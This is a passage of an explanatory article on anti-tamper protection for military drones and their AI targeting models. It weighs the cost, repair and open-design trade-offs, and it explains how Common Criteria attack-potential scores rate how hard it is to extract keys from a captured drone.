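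Shielding and casing add weight, which shortens flights. The power a small multi-rotor drone needs to hover rises roughly with its mass to the power of 1.5, so adding 50 grams to a 1.5-kilogram drone raises its power needs by about 5 per cent and shortens a 20-minute flight by about a minute. Extra computing uses much less energy. If encryption or obfuscation makes a 10-watt computer draw 2 watts more, the increase is about 1 per cent of the roughly 200 watts the motors might use. The slower processing they cause matters more than the extra electricity, because a drone that analyses fewer images per second may lose a moving target.

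Protection also makes repairs harder. Huber and Scott warn that technicians cannot safely open a cover if doing so sets off an explosive. Front-line workshops also often build one working drone from two broken ones, but if the owner has paired each drone's computer, camera and flight controller with cryptographic keys, parts from one won't work in the other. The owner can give workshops a device that registers replacement parts, but the enemy may capture that device, which would be more useful to them than any single drone.

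Armed forces also want open designs, in which cameras, radios and software from different companies work together through published interfaces. If the drone's manufacturer alone holds the signing key for secure boot, it can block competitors' software, but if every supplier can sign, a captor needs to steal only one supplier's key. An owner could leave most of the drone open and put the model in one sealed module that accepts images and returns target positions. But a captor can then feed images to the module through its published interface and train a functional copy of the model on the outputs.

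### Should the owner simply accept capture?

Some designers accept that the enemy will capture their drones, so they put as little of value in them as they can. Anduril's founder said this about the Dive-LD. *Evolution of the Shahed-136* (Tripathi, 2026) describes an older example, the Shahed-136, as a product of commercial-grade components and improved open-source technology. The United States and Ukraine both copied it, but encryption could not have kept its airframe secret.

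The strongest argument for this approach is that it frees money for more drones and faster updates. An attritable drone is also a bad place for an owner's best protection, since the enemy would collect hundreds of examples to practise on. Tim Teitelbaum, whose company GrammaTech makes software protection, suggested in Military & Aerospace Electronics that a very good technique might be best saved "for the crown jewels".

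The main argument against leaving valuable software out of cheap drones is that designers keep adding more of it. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports on an American interceptor drone meant to be expendable. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force is developing software that would let it find and ram small enemy drones by itself. Without that software, there would be no reason to buy the drone.

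General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells hardware security, argued in 2026 that anti-tamper features should be compulsory in every American weapons programme. It pointed to aircraft that the United States had lost in Iran and to reports that Iran had recovered unexploded American guided bombs. The company would profit from such a rule, and its examples are crewed aircraft and precision munitions, so they show little about drones that cost a few hundred dollars. But it makes a fair point that crude early copies of American weapons improve steadily, and a captor can improve stolen software too.

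On balance, an owner should turn on the protections already built into its drones' computers, even in the cheapest drone, because they stop a front-line unit that captures one from reading launch sites and code, at almost no cost per aircraft. Paying for sealed modules and special chips makes sense only for an AI model that took years to develop or that also flies in more expensive aircraft. For an ordinary tracker, the owner would do better to spend the money on updates.

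### Rating how hard an attack is

To make any of these estimates, an owner needs to know how long a protection would last, which a certificate level does not show. The closest thing to a standard measure comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of commercial products such as smart cards. Evaluators score each successful attack on five factors: the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the inside knowledge needed, the difficulty of getting access to the product, and the equipment needed. Harder attacks score more points, and a product is rated by its lowest-scoring successful attack.

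Suppose an expert (6 points) needs between one and two months (7) and specialised equipment (4) to extract a drone's key, using only public information (0). If the drone is one of hundreds lying in fields, access adds no points and the attack scores 17, which the scheme's general method calls moderate. Difficult access to the same computer in a guarded building would add 10 points. The total would then be 27, and the top category ends at 24. A certificate that assumed the guarded building would badly overstate how well the computer resists a captor.

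The score also falls once somebody has found an attack. A competent technician (3 points) who receives the finished method as a file might need less than a day (0) and ordinary tools (0), for a total of 3. Smart card evaluators therefore score finding an attack separately from repeating it. For drones, the score for repeating it matters more, because a captor who finds the method once can use it on every drone captured later.

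Armed forces seldom publish comparable results for weapons. The United States acknowledges that its weapons contain anti-tamper measures but does not say what they are, because many of them are much less effective against an attacker who expects them. The independent evaluations that the 2015 directive requires therefore stay inside the government. This secrecy is reasonable, but it can also hide weak protection from the buyers and allies who rely on it. Outsiders have to judge mostly by published attacks on commercial chips. These attacks are good evidence about a drone built around a Jetson, but much weaker evidence about one with custom military electronics.
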